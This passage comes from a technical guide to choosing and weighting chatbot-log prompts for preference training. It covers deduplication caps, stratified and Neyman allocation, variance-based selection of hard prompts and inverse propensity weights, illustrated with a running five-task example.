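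There is no standard similarity threshold. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* also uses 0.7, but with a different embedding model, and the same score can correspond to different degrees of similarity in different models. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, uses 0.7 to match comparable prompts, 0.95 to group near-duplicates and 0.99 to identify near-verbatim copies.

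### Why a cap differs from deletion

Removing all duplicates leaves one copy of each prompt, so a question asked by twenty people gets the same weight as a question asked by one. A cap of 25 copies per prompt would keep that ratio at 20 to 1 and cut only prompts that appear more than 25 times. Keeping some copies also lets several annotators judge the same prompt, which shows how much people disagree about it.

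Chatbot Arena capped each prompt at 25 occurrences, the frequency at the 99.9th percentile. The cap affected the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 in all, which were mostly greetings in various languages. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) explains that greetings were overrepresented because many first-time visitors type something like "hello". The cap removed about 8.6% of votes. It was meant to make the chatbot leaderboard more accurate, and a developer who wants training data might choose a different cap.

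A cap can also apply to the sender. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, and Meta caps each of its chatbot characters at 3% of the sample. These caps don't require judging whether two prompts mean the same thing, and they matter most for rare tasks. Suppose one tax adviser wrote 4,000 of the 10,000 prompts about forms. If the developer drew 2,000 form prompts to meet the equal-shares target, about 800 would come from that adviser. With a cap of 200, the log keeps 6,200 form prompts, and the adviser supplies about 65 of the 2,000. The cap makes forms a smaller part of the log, but the sample of form prompts is much better.

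User caps only work if the developer can tell users apart. WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their IP address, so it might count a whole university as one user, or one person with a phone and a laptop as two. The LMSYS-Chat-1M release has no user identifiers, so developers can't apply a user cap to it.

### How repetitive public logs are

How repetitive a log looks depends heavily on the rule used to define duplicates. Suh and colleagues filtered two releases of WildChat. They first removed conversations that were identical throughout, including the chatbot's replies, so the same prompt with a different reply survived. They applied the 7-gram filter after discarding conversations in other languages.

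| | WildChat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at the start | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| After removing identical conversations | 826,319 (−1.4%) | 2,869,082 (−10.3%) |
| English conversations before the 7-gram filter | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| After the 7-gram filter | 301,396 (−36.5%) | 247,830 (−75.6%) |

For the larger release, Suh and colleagues also removed conversations that overlapped with the smaller one before applying the 7-gram filter. They read the drop of three-quarters as a sign that frequently repeated queries are very common in that log. This is probably right, but the filter also removes different requests that share a stock phrase, so the true share of repeats is likely lower. Pasted templates were little help to them because they were training a language model to imitate users, but a chatbot still has to answer people who paste templates.

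Arena's log looks more varied. Arena examined 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024 and counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.7. About 75% of each day's prompts had no such match on any previous day. This share started higher, because the first prompts had few earlier ones to match, then settled between 70% and 80%. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Other repeats were tests that people like to give a new model, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". The share of new prompts fell sharply in the week of 8 August, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and many users asked about strawberries.

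Users also often send the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. These same-user repeats probably made up about a fifth of Arena's prompts, but this is only an estimate because Arena gives 65% once as the share of prompts seen before and once as the share of unique prompts. Only the second reading fits the other figures. If 35 of every 100 prompts are repeats, and 60% of those come from the same user on the same day, deleting these same-user repeats removes 21 prompts and leaves 79, of which 65 (82%) are unique. Arena reports 80% after this step, while the first reading would give 57%.

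A log with many repeat users also contains less information than the same number of independent conversations. Kireyev estimated how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. One sample, which deliberately over-represented risky prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, had 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users. When Kireyev accounted for the tendency of conversations from the same user to be similar, the standard error grew by a factor of 6.55. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the estimate was only about as precise as one from $29{,}936/6.55^2 \approx 700$ independent conversations. This was the largest increase in the study, and it applies only to that estimate. It was so large partly because many users in the sample kept resubmitting requests that the model had refused.

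Heavy use by the same people also shows up in the study's largest sample, where 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from an IP address that appeared more than once.

### What the cap does to the running example

Capping the meal-planning template at 25 copies removes 59,975 prompts and leaves 940,025. The table shows how a random draw of 10,000 prompts would change.

| Task | Prompts before | Prompts after | Pairs before | Pairs after | Target |
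|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 500,000 | 440,025 | 5,000 | 4,681 | 2,000 |
| Writing | 300,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 3,191 | 2,000 |
| Coding | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1,500 | 1,596 | 2,000 |
| Document summaries | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400 | 426 | 2,000 |
| Tax and legal forms | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 106 | 2,000 |

Everyday questions fall from 50% of the log to 46.8%, while forms rise only from 1% to 1.06%. The cap frees about 600 judgements, but because prompts are still drawn in proportion to what remains in the log, 281 of these go to other everyday questions and six go to forms.

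In general, if a developer removes a fraction $d$ of the log and none of it belongs to a given task, that task's share rises from $p$ to

$$\frac{p}{1-d}.$$

Removing 6% of the log therefore barely increases a rare task's share. Even a filter as severe as the one that removed 75.6% of English conversations from WildChat-4.8M would raise the share of forms only to about 4%. To reach 20% by deletion alone, the developer would have to discard 96% of the other prompts, most of which aren't duplicates. The sixth task has no prompts, so its share would stay at zero.

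Deduplication can make a rare task rarer. People who need help with a form often copy its official wording, which a 7-gram filter would treat as a template. If the filter removed 3,000 of the 10,000 form prompts along with the meal-planning template, form prompts would fall to 0.75% of the log. A developer should therefore count how many prompts each rule removes from each task before applying it.

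### Losing real demand

The 60,000 people who pasted the meal-planning template may all have wanted a meal plan. If so, the request is 6% of the traffic, and a poor answer to it affects more people than poor answers about forms would. Capping the log at 25 copies of the template leaves 940,025 prompts, and a random draw of 10,000 would probably include none of those copies. Applying the cap to the annotation sample instead would keep 25 judgements on the request, enough to notice if the chatbot is handling it badly.

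It helps to look at who is repeating a request. A thousand copies from a thousand users are better evidence of demand than a thousand from one user, who may be running a script. Even requests repeated by many separate users can be misleading, as with the strawberry question, since few of them needed to know the answer. It makes sense to record the original counts before removing any copies. A target mix based on traffic should use those counts, because the deduplicated log no longer shows how often people ask for each thing.

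### When different requests look the same

Changing one word in a conversation usually doesn't change which answer is better, but sometimes it does. Suppose the nurse in Lille asks about a shift change at two days' notice and a colleague asks about one at two weeks' notice. Their questions are almost identical, but the rule might allow one change and forbid the other. A developer who keeps only one of these questions loses a chance to train the reward model to account for the notice period.

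Kireyev gives a real pair of prompts with a similarity of 0.90. Both users filled in the same template, one asking for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours and the other for something harmful to say when destroying someone else's house. The model refused the first request and answered the second. Any of the 0.7 thresholds would merge two such prompts if the embedding model gave them a similar score, and the log would lose a contrast useful for teaching a chatbot what to refuse.

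Arena set its similarity threshold by reading examples and deciding when two prompts were equivalent. For preference training, a better test is whether a good answer to one prompt would also be a good answer to the other. The developer can sample pairs of prompts at several levels of similarity, have someone who knows the subject apply this test, and set the threshold where nearly all pairs pass. Legal and medical questions will probably need a higher threshold than requests for recipes.

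These filters can also fail on languages other than English. RMGAP kept only English prompts by excluding most characters outside the basic English set. This is reasonable for an English benchmark, but in a multilingual log it would delete the nurse's question because of the "ô" in "hôpital". The tidying step is even riskier. If a programmer interprets "letters and digits" as a to z and 0 to 9, every question in Arabic turns into an empty string, and exact matching then deletes all but one of them. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a filter based on seven-word runs won't work on them without extra software to split the text into words.

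Embeddings avoid these problems but may have others. A model trained on little text in a language may place unrelated questions in that language close together, so a threshold chosen on English examples could delete too much. A good multilingual model places translations close together, so a French question about notice periods and its English translation could count as duplicates, although one user works under French law and the other under British law. The simplest precaution is to deduplicate within each language and repeat the threshold check in every language that matters.

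### Does deduplication improve the trained model?

The nearest experiments in preference training added repeated prompts rather than removing them from a log. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chatbots, started with 64,000 prompts that had four responses each. Four responses can form six different pairs, so researchers could expand the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 without new prompts. A model trained with DPO on the largest version did about as well on average as one trained on the smallest, and slightly worse on tests of reading comprehension, school mathematics and general chat. In a separate experiment, adding unique prompts noticeably improved results on several measures.

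*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper by the developers of the Ling language models, reports a similar result. Adding new responses to prompts already in the dataset made DPO results slightly worse. The paper gives no figures, so the drop could be within the normal variation between training runs.

Both results suggest that new judgements on an old prompt help much less than judgements on a new one. If so, using the 600 freed judgements on different questions should help a little. But the Tulu 3 experiment repeated prompts across the whole dataset and left the mix of topics roughly unchanged, whereas a log might contain one request 60,000 times and most others only once. The experiment also increased the number of pairs. Neither experiment shows how much capping a few very popular prompts would improve a model trained on a fixed number of pairs.

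Repeats can do more harm to a reward model, depending on how the developer handles them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when OpenAI shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The pairs from one ranking are closely related, and each response appeared in up to eight of them. OpenAI solved this without deleting any pairs by putting all those from one prompt in the same training step and averaging their losses. Accuracy on held-out data improved greatly. A developer could similarly divide the weight of each copy of a logged prompt by the number of copies, though this saves no money if annotators have already judged them all.

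Much of deduplication's reputation comes from pretraining, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) concluded that deduplication improves models, and its experiments covered both approximate matching and the removal of exact repeated passages. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Hernandez and colleagues in which duplicated text made training unstable and led to overfitting. This evidence only partly applies to preference training, because a model in pretraining learns to reproduce the repeated text itself, while preference training doesn't teach it to write the prompt.

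Fine-tuning on example answers is a closer comparison. The Ling developers embedded prompts and responses from their fine-tuning data, much of it synthetic, and removed the most similar 10% to 20% without hurting the model's core abilities. This suggests moderate deduplication is safe, but they don't report that it improved the model. None of these experiments compares training on preference pairs from a chatbot log before and after deduplication.

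The case for removing duplicates is stronger for test data. If copies of a prompt are in both the training set and the test set, a reward model can score well by memorizing them. For this reason, the survey recommends deduplicating before splitting the data. OpenAI went further and split InstructGPT's data by user, so that no user's prompts were in both sets, but a template shared by many users can still end up in both. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found substantial duplication between different months of Arena data, so splitting by date can also leave copies in both sets. After any split, developers should still remove training prompts that closely match a test prompt.

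## Drawing prompts by stratum

Capping the meal-planning template raised the share of forms in the log only from 1% to 1.06%, because the developer still drew prompts at random from the rest. With stratified sampling, the developer sets the mix directly by drawing a chosen number of prompts at random from each stratum. The draw takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to choose the numbers and to make sure that a later step, such as picking the hardest prompts, doesn't change them.

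### Dividing 10,000 pairs among five tasks

Proportional allocation gives each task the same share of the sample as it has of the log. In the running example before the cap, with a million prompts and a budget of 10,000 pairs, every prompt has a 1% chance of being drawn, called its inclusion probability. A plain random draw would give the same shares on average, but it might contain from about 80 to 120 prompts about forms, while the stratified draw contains exactly 100.

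Equal allocation takes 2,000 prompts from each task. Because the tasks differ in size, a form prompt is fifty times as likely to be drawn as an everyday question (inclusion probabilities of 20% and 0.4%).

Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is a rule for estimating an average as precisely as possible. Suppose the developer wants to know what fraction of the chatbot's answers are acceptable across all its traffic. If task $k$ has share $p_k$ of the traffic, $n_k$ judged prompts, and a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$ among its individual results, the variance of the estimate is

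$$\sum_k \frac{p_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}{n_k}.$$

For a fixed total, this is smallest when $n_k$ is proportional to $p_k\sigma_k$, so large tasks and unpredictable tasks get more pairs. Suppose 90% of answers are acceptable for everyday questions and summaries, 80% for writing and coding, and 50% for forms. A yes-or-no result with probability $q$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

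| Task | Prompts in the log | Proportional draw | Equal draw | Inclusion probability in the equal draw | Neyman draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 500,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 4,323 |
| Writing | 300,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.67% | 3,458 |
| Coding | 150,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1.33% | 1,729 |
| Document summaries | 40,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 5% | 346 |
| Tax and legal forms | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 20% | 144 |

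Forms are the most unpredictable task here, but they get only 144 pairs because a task with 1% of the traffic has little effect on the overall average. They would need to be about 25 times as variable as every other task to get 2,000. In this example, the rule improves on a proportional draw only about as much as 220 extra pairs would. If a judgement on task $k$ costs $c_k$, the best $n_k$ is proportional to $p_k\sigma_k/\sqrt{c_k}$. Using a tax specialist who charges four times as much as other annotators to judge the forms would therefore roughly halve the number of form pairs.

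An equal draw can also produce an estimate for all traffic, if the developer averages the five results using the traffic shares as weights. The estimate is less precise because it leans on only 2,000 everyday questions for half of its value. If all tasks are equally variable, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2/n_k} = \frac{2{,}000}{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.15^2+0.04^2+0.01^2} \approx 5{,}490.$$

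The equal draw loses almost half of the effective sample, but this only slightly reduces the precision of the overall figure. If the reward model agrees with annotators on 70% of pairs in every task, moving from the proportional to the equal draw raises the standard error of the overall figure from 0.46 to 0.62 percentage points, but lowers the standard error for forms from 4.6 points to 1.0. With only the 100 forms pairs in the proportional draw, the developer could hardly tell a reward model that is right about forms 70% of the time from one that is right 65% of the time.

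All of this concerns measurement, and the best numbers for training can differ. Under the square-root assumption used earlier to choose a target mix, a developer who cares only about current traffic should take 305 form pairs, about twice what Neyman allocation gives. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) derives a more general rule. The developer generates many responses to each prompt, and the rule spreads a fixed number of human judgements over the possible pairs, favouring those that should most improve a policy trained with DPO. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's public preference data, this made better use of the judgements than common ways of choosing pairs. But the rule maximises an average over the prompts in the pool, so forms would get 1% of the weight if they were 1% of the pool, and the developer still has to choose the target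 mix.

A stratum can also be too small for its quota. Splitting a budget of 100,000 pairs equally among the five logged tasks would give each 20,000, but the log has only 10,000 form prompts. The developer could take all of them and use the rest of the quota for second opinions or other tasks. The sixth task has no logged prompts, so the log can't fill any quota for it.

### How Nvidia and Meta drew their prompts

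Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed accounts of stratified sampling for preference data. The researchers started mainly from ShareGPT. They removed non-English prompts because their annotators were fluent only in English, and prompts containing code because the annotators weren't programmers. They then clustered the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled uniformly across them. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts, or about eleven per topic.

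The team then sampled by difficulty. A language model rated the complexity of each prompt on a five-point scale, and the team gave the highest level twice the weight of each other level. If every level had enough prompts, a third of the sample would come from the top level and a sixth from each of the others.

Sampling by one property and then by another can undo the first step. Suppose a developer samples topics equally and gets 1,000 recipe requests, of which 100 are complex, and 1,000 questions about contracts, of which 700 are complex. The developer then draws two complex prompts from this pool for every simple one. Recipes make up three-quarters of the simple prompts but only an eighth of the complex ones, so they fall from half of the sample to a third. The developer can avoid this by treating each combination of topic and complexity as its own stratum. But 1,000 topics and five complexity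 levels would make 5,000 strata with about two prompts in each, so the method is much better suited to a developer with a dozen broad tasks.

The first step, removing prompts, matters more for the nurse in Lille. Her question is in French, so its inclusion probability would have been zero. Removing such prompts was sensible for a team without French-speaking annotators, since a badly judged pair may be worse than none, but no later weighting could restore them. Nvidia also expected ShareGPT to contain few requests for summarising, extracting information or answering questions from a supplied document, so it added a small number of its own prompts for those tasks.

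*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 preference pairs: 46% general, 22% code, 20% multilingual and 12% science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The team drew the general and STEM prompts from WildChat, stratified by topic and complexity, and the code and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, stratified by language. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM pairs, software engineering experience for the code pairs and fluency in the relevant language for the multilingual pairs.

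The team did not follow the log's proportions when setting the four broad shares, but within the code and multilingual groups, the languages keep roughly the shares they have in ShareGPT. Python accounts for 38.2% of the code pairs and Bash for 1.0%, which is about 90 pairs. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of the multilingual pairs, French for 10.1% and Indonesian for 2.1%. Mostly following the log within groups is a reasonable compromise, since training on one language may help a reward model with another. But a developer who wants to know whether the chatbot handles Indonesian well would have only about 170 pairs to check.

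Too many properties matter at once in Meta's character chatbots to give every combination its own stratum, so Nie and colleagues instead adjust the filtered traffic to satisfy a list of constraints. Two constraints have fixed values, the 3% cap per character and the 10% floor for opening exchanges. The cap means a sample must include at least 34 characters. The team also tracks region, language, the user's purpose, conversation length, and prompt quality and difficulty, but gives no target figures for these.

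Meta's team gives priority to high-quality prompts, defined as those the model understands and responds to well, because they yield clearer training signals. A task that the chatbot does badly would therefore lose prompts under the quality rule but gain them under the difficulty rule. The net effect depends on settings that the paper doesn't give. Nie and colleagues also don't report how removing the cap, the floor or any other constraint affects the trained model.

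### HelpSteer2's results have several possible causes

The most cited evidence for HelpSteer2 is the score of a reward model trained on it on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes a prompt if it scores the better response higher. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets. It scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 79.1% after training on Open Assistant, an older public dataset.

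The prompts were only one of the differences. At least three people rated each HelpSteer2 response, and the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations. The responses came from a wide range of newer models and from human writers. Training also made two passes over HelpSteer2 and one over Open Assistant, because the datasets differed in size. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO results depend mainly on the quality of the winning responses. That finding may not carry over to reward models, but it makes the better responses a plausible explanation.

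The scores by category don't clearly show that the sampling caused HelpSteer2's advantage either. The two reward models tied at 91.3% on ordinary chat and were close on reasoning, at 90.7% and 89.9%. HelpSteer2's advantage came from difficult chat prompts (80.3% against 59.2%) and safety (92.8% against 76.0%). Doubling the weight of complex prompts might have raised the difficult chat score, but so might more careful annotation.

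Nvidia had filtered code out of the training prompts, but the missing stratum apparently did no visible damage to the RewardBench reasoning score, which covers code. This may be partly because Llama 3 had already learned a good deal about code, and partly because of the benchmark itself. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues point out that correct answers to RewardBench's mathematics problems use a different format from incorrect ones, so a reward model can pass by recognising the format. They consider RewardBench no longer relevant for strong reward models, partly for this reason and partly because the best ones exceed 95%. On two newer tests, their own reward models beat the best previous results by about ten percentage points, but again the prompts, responses and annotators had all changed together.

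### Experiments that change only the prompts

A cleaner test would change only the choice of prompts and keep the base model, the method of generating and judging responses, and the training method the same. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *R.I.P.* with 20,000 English prompts from WildChat. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 64 responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response, as the winner, with the lowest-scoring one, as the loser. They then trained the same Llama model with DPO, either on all the prompts or on a selection.

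The paper's own method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), identifies bad prompts from their responses. A vague or garbled prompt should produce some very poor answers and a wide spread of quality. The best version kept a prompt only if its losing response was above the median for losing responses in both length and score, and the score gap between its winning and losing responses was below the median. This left 4,538 prompts. The table shows how the resulting models did on three tests in which a language model grades the answers. The third-to-last column is a win rate adjusted for answer length.

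| Training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Unfiltered, with a less extreme losing response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Selected for diverse topics and intents | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Selected by a model that judged prompts useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

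Choosing prompts can clearly matter. RIP beat the full set with less than a quarter of the prompts, and it scored 58.5 on AlpacaEval 2 with 20,000 prompts filtered from a larger pool, a comparison that holds the number of prompts fixed. However, the second row keeps the same prompts and replaces the worst of the 64 responses with one from the bottom quarter of the scores. This achieves about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and nearly three-quarters on WildBench, so much of the benefit on those two tests may come from avoiding terrible losing responses, whichever prompts they answer.

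The selection for diversity is the closest experiment to stratified sampling. A model tagged each prompt with its topics and intents, and prompts were skipped if the selected set already contained their tags. Compared with no filtering, this lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.3 points and raised the other two scores by about two points each. The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of two to three points, so the gain there could be noise. The selection also halved the dataset, and Yu and colleagues found performance was still improving as the unfiltered data grew towards 20,000 prompts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether diversity itself helps or hurts.

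RIP also improved training on HelpSteer2, whose prompts Nvidia had already balanced by topic and complexity. Keeping 5,081 of the 10,161 prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6. The best rule here used only the length of the losing response. Evidently, a dataset balanced by topic can still contain many pairs that aren't worth training on.

*Data-DPO* (2026) gives stronger support for combining selection with diversity, though on a different kind of data. It selects a tenth of a dataset for training models that answer questions about images. Selecting only by a learned score for what suits the model gave a summary result of 92.3, below the 95.3 from a random tenth, because the chosen examples were too alike. Adding a diversity term raised the result to 99.3, and adding a quality term as well raised it to 102.6. Because this is not preference training on a chatbot log, the result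 supports the general worry about concentration more than it supports any particular quota.

None of these experiments compares a proportional draw with an equal draw from the same log. The tests would make such a comparison difficult. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena and WildBench from WildChat, so both contain mostly the kinds of requests that are common in chatbot logs. An equal draw could make a model much better at helping with tax forms without changing either score.

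### How picking hard prompts can undo the strata

Developers like to collect judgements on hard prompts, where the chatbot has more to learn. Meta used to select the prompts with the lowest average reward, which over-represented role-play and romance fourfold. A modest difference in scores is enough to cause this. Suppose role-play makes up 10% of prompts, and average rewards follow a bell curve with the same spread for every task. If the curve for role-play is centred 1.25 standard deviations below the curve for other prompts, role-play will make up 40% of the lowest-scoring tenth of all prompts.

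The lower scores don't necessarily mean worse responses, because a Bradley-Terry reward can include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which at Meta apparently varied with the length of the conversation. Suppose a reward model scores three responses to an everyday question at 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and three responses in a role-play at −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1. The old rule picks the role-play because its average is lower. But the role-play scores barely differ, while the scores for the everyday question imply a 95% chance that the best response beats the worst. Adding 3 to all the role-play scores would leave every predicted preference unchanged but raise their average from −1.0 to 2.0, so the old rule would pick the everyday question instead. The variances would stay the same, at 1.5 for the everyday question and less than 0.01 for the role-play.

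Role-play could also be harder. HelpSteer2 allows a rough check because its annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a fixed scale from 0 to 4. Longer conversations got only slightly lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.05 between the number of turns and helpfulness. The chatbots and conversations differed from Meta's, but the weak correlation is consistent with most of Meta's length effect being an artefact. Another possible remedy is to train the reward model to predict such ratings, as Nvidia did. This puts scores for different prompts on the same scale, provided that annotators use the scale in the same way for every task.

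Nie and colleagues don't report how their switch to ranking by score variance affected the mix of tasks or the quality of the trained model. Elsewhere in the paper, they list both low reward and high variance as reasons for selecting a prompt for reinforcement learning, so they may have kept part of the old rule.

Ranking by variance removes the arbitrary offset, but it doesn't keep the strata balanced, because responses to some tasks naturally vary more than others. Two programs that look alike may differ in whether they run, while two replies to "good morning" can hardly differ. Yu and colleagues found groups of coding, software and other technical questions among the prompts that RIP had removed for their large gaps. Selecting for high variance across a whole log would probably favour such questions, while RIP's selection for small gaps disfavours them.

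RIP's other two rules can empty a stratum. In the unfiltered sample, 12.3% of prompts were potentially unsafe, meaning that a leading model refused them at least once in three attempts. Filtering removed all of them, because refusals are short and get low scores. The researchers count this as a benefit, but a developer who wants the chatbot to learn when to refuse and when not to would lose every such example from the log. The length rule probably also removes many everyday questions with short correct answers.

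The remedy is to set the quotas first and rank prompts only within each stratum. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin et al., 2025), a later paper that shares several authors with RIP, uses a version of this. It reports that a single score threshold for all prompts shifted the mix of topics, because scores were distributed differently in each topic. It instead generates batches of similar prompts and keeps the best one from each batch, so that each prompt is compared only with similar ones.

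Whether to choose high- or low-variance prompts within a stratum is less settled. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, favour high variance. They measure the variance of predicted preferences between pairs of responses, and prove that a low-variance prompt can cause only small updates in DPO. In their experiments, high-variance prompts produced better models than random or low-variance ones. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, worked better than training on all of it. Their example of a valuable prompt, which RIP would probably discard, is a request for help with hacking a computer, to which responses range from refusal to full instructions.

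Other results also conflict. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed a reward model that is always right and found that pairs with large reward gaps trained better models, especially small ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours difficult pairs, which have small gaps, and reports better results than other selection methods with the same amount of data. Researchers also define difficulty differently. Meta calls a prompt hard when its responses vary widely, but Wibisono and colleagues call a pair easy when its two responses are far apart, so Meta's hard prompts produce many pairs that Wibisono and colleagues would call easy.

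The quality of the log may explain some of the disagreement. Two language models classified 22.9% of RIP's raw WildChat prompts as low quality, such as fragments of stories or code with no request. Responses to a fragment vary because each one answers a different possible request. Once a developer removes such prompts, a wide spread is more likely to reflect differences in how well the chatbot did the task. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so a developer would be wise to try both directions on a small sample before committing the whole budget.

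In the running example, the developer could draw 10,000 candidates at random from each task, five times the quota, and generate eight responses to each. For forms, every forms prompt in the log would be a candidate. The 400,000 responses would cost far less than human judgements. Keeping the 2,000 candidates with the highest variance in each task would preserve the equal shares, but those prompts would no longer be typical of their task, so the reward model's accuracy on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary requests. The developer could fill 200 of the 2,000 places in each task at random and record which ones. Accuracy on those 200 would give a rough estimate for ordinary requests, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The random places would also include a few prompts like the nurse's, which ranking by variance tends to miss.

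## Weighting examples by inverse propensity

Drawing equal numbers of prompts from each task helps only a developer who hasn't yet paid for annotation. Suppose the developer in the running example has already bought 10,000 judgements on prompts drawn in the same proportions as the log, so only 100 of them concern tax and legal forms. The developer can make forms count for a fifth of the training loss by giving each of those 100 judgements a larger weight. This takes a line of code and no new data, but a fifth of the loss then depends on only 100 judgements.

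### How a weight replaces one mix with another

Let $q(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in the data, $p(x)$ its share in the target mix, and $\ell(x)$ the reward model's average loss on it. The loss under the target mix is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell]=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, so $q(x)$ must be above zero wherever $p(x)$ is, which is called the support condition. The identity also assumes that people judge responses to a given prompt the same way in the log and in the target. Statisticians call this setting covariate shift, and the weighting method is usually credited to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. A nurse and a hospital manager might type the same question about shift changes but prefer different answers. If nurses make up more of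 the target than of the log, the assumption fails, and weighting by question can't correct for it.

With strata, the weight is simply the task's target share divided by its share of the data. It goes in front of each pair's term in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

A pair whose winner scores one point above its loser normally adds 0.31 to the sum. With a weight of 20, it adds 6.3, as much as 20 copies would. Showing the model that pair more often has the same effect on average, but each form pair then comes up 20 times in a pass of 10,000 draws, which makes it easier to memorise.

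Inverse propensity weighting gets its name from the case where the target is every occasion on which someone has a task. In that case, a task's share of the data is proportional to its share of those occasions times its propensity, so the weight is proportional to one over the propensity. With the invented figures from the first section, an employment-law pair should get about 24 times the weight of a debugging pair.

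### What the weights cost in the running example

The table gives each task's weight when the target is an equal fifth for each, then each task's share of the total weight under four schemes.

| Task | Pairs | Weight | Full weights | Weights clipped at 5 | Square roots of the weights | Full weights on an equal draw (a mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5,000 | 0.4 | 20% | 23.5% | 36.4% | 1.5% |
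| Writing | 3,000 | 0.67 | 20% | 23.5% | 28.2% | 2.4% |
| Coding | 1,500 | 1.33 | 20% | 23.5% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Document summaries | 400 | 5 | 20% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| Tax and legal forms | 100 | 20 | 20% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 73.0% |
| Effective sample size | | | 1,825 | 4,180 | 7,540 | 3,510 |

The effective sample size comes from the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

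which equals the number of pairs when all weights are the same and falls as they become more uneven. The formula assumes that results vary equally within every task. Here the full weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 54,800, which gives 1,825. The 100 form pairs account for 40,000 of that 54,800, so they cause most of the loss in precision.

If the reward model agrees with annotators on 70% of pairs in every task, the weighted data give an estimate of its overall agreement under the target mix with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs drawn equally from the five tasks, the standard error would be about 0.46 points. The developer would need about 54,800 proportionally drawn pairs to match that with weighting. These figures apply to evaluating a fixed reward model, and the effect on a model trained on the data may differ.

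Weighting is therefore useful mainly for data that has already been annotated. If the log still has unannotated prompts, annotating even a small number of them helps more than weighting alone. Adding 1,000 new form pairs to the existing 10,000 pairs and recalculating the weights would raise the effective sample size from 1,825 to about 5,420, while still giving each task a fifth of the total weight.

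The last column of the table shows the effect of correcting the same skew twice. An equal draw already gives each task 20% of the pairs, so every weight should be 1. If the developer still applies weights calculated from the original log, forms get 73% of the total and everyday questions get 1.5%. This mistake is easy to make when one team samples the data and another trains on it. The denominator of each weight has to be the task's share of the final dataset, after deduplication, caps and quotas. For example, capping the meal-planning template cuts everyday questions from 50% to 46.8% of the log, so their weight in a proportional draw should rise from 0.4 to about 0.43.

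### Three kinds of propensity, and how to find them

A judgement reaches the dataset only if someone sends the prompt, the chatbot produces those two responses, and somebody compares them. Each step has its own propensity, and the full weight multiplies three corrections:

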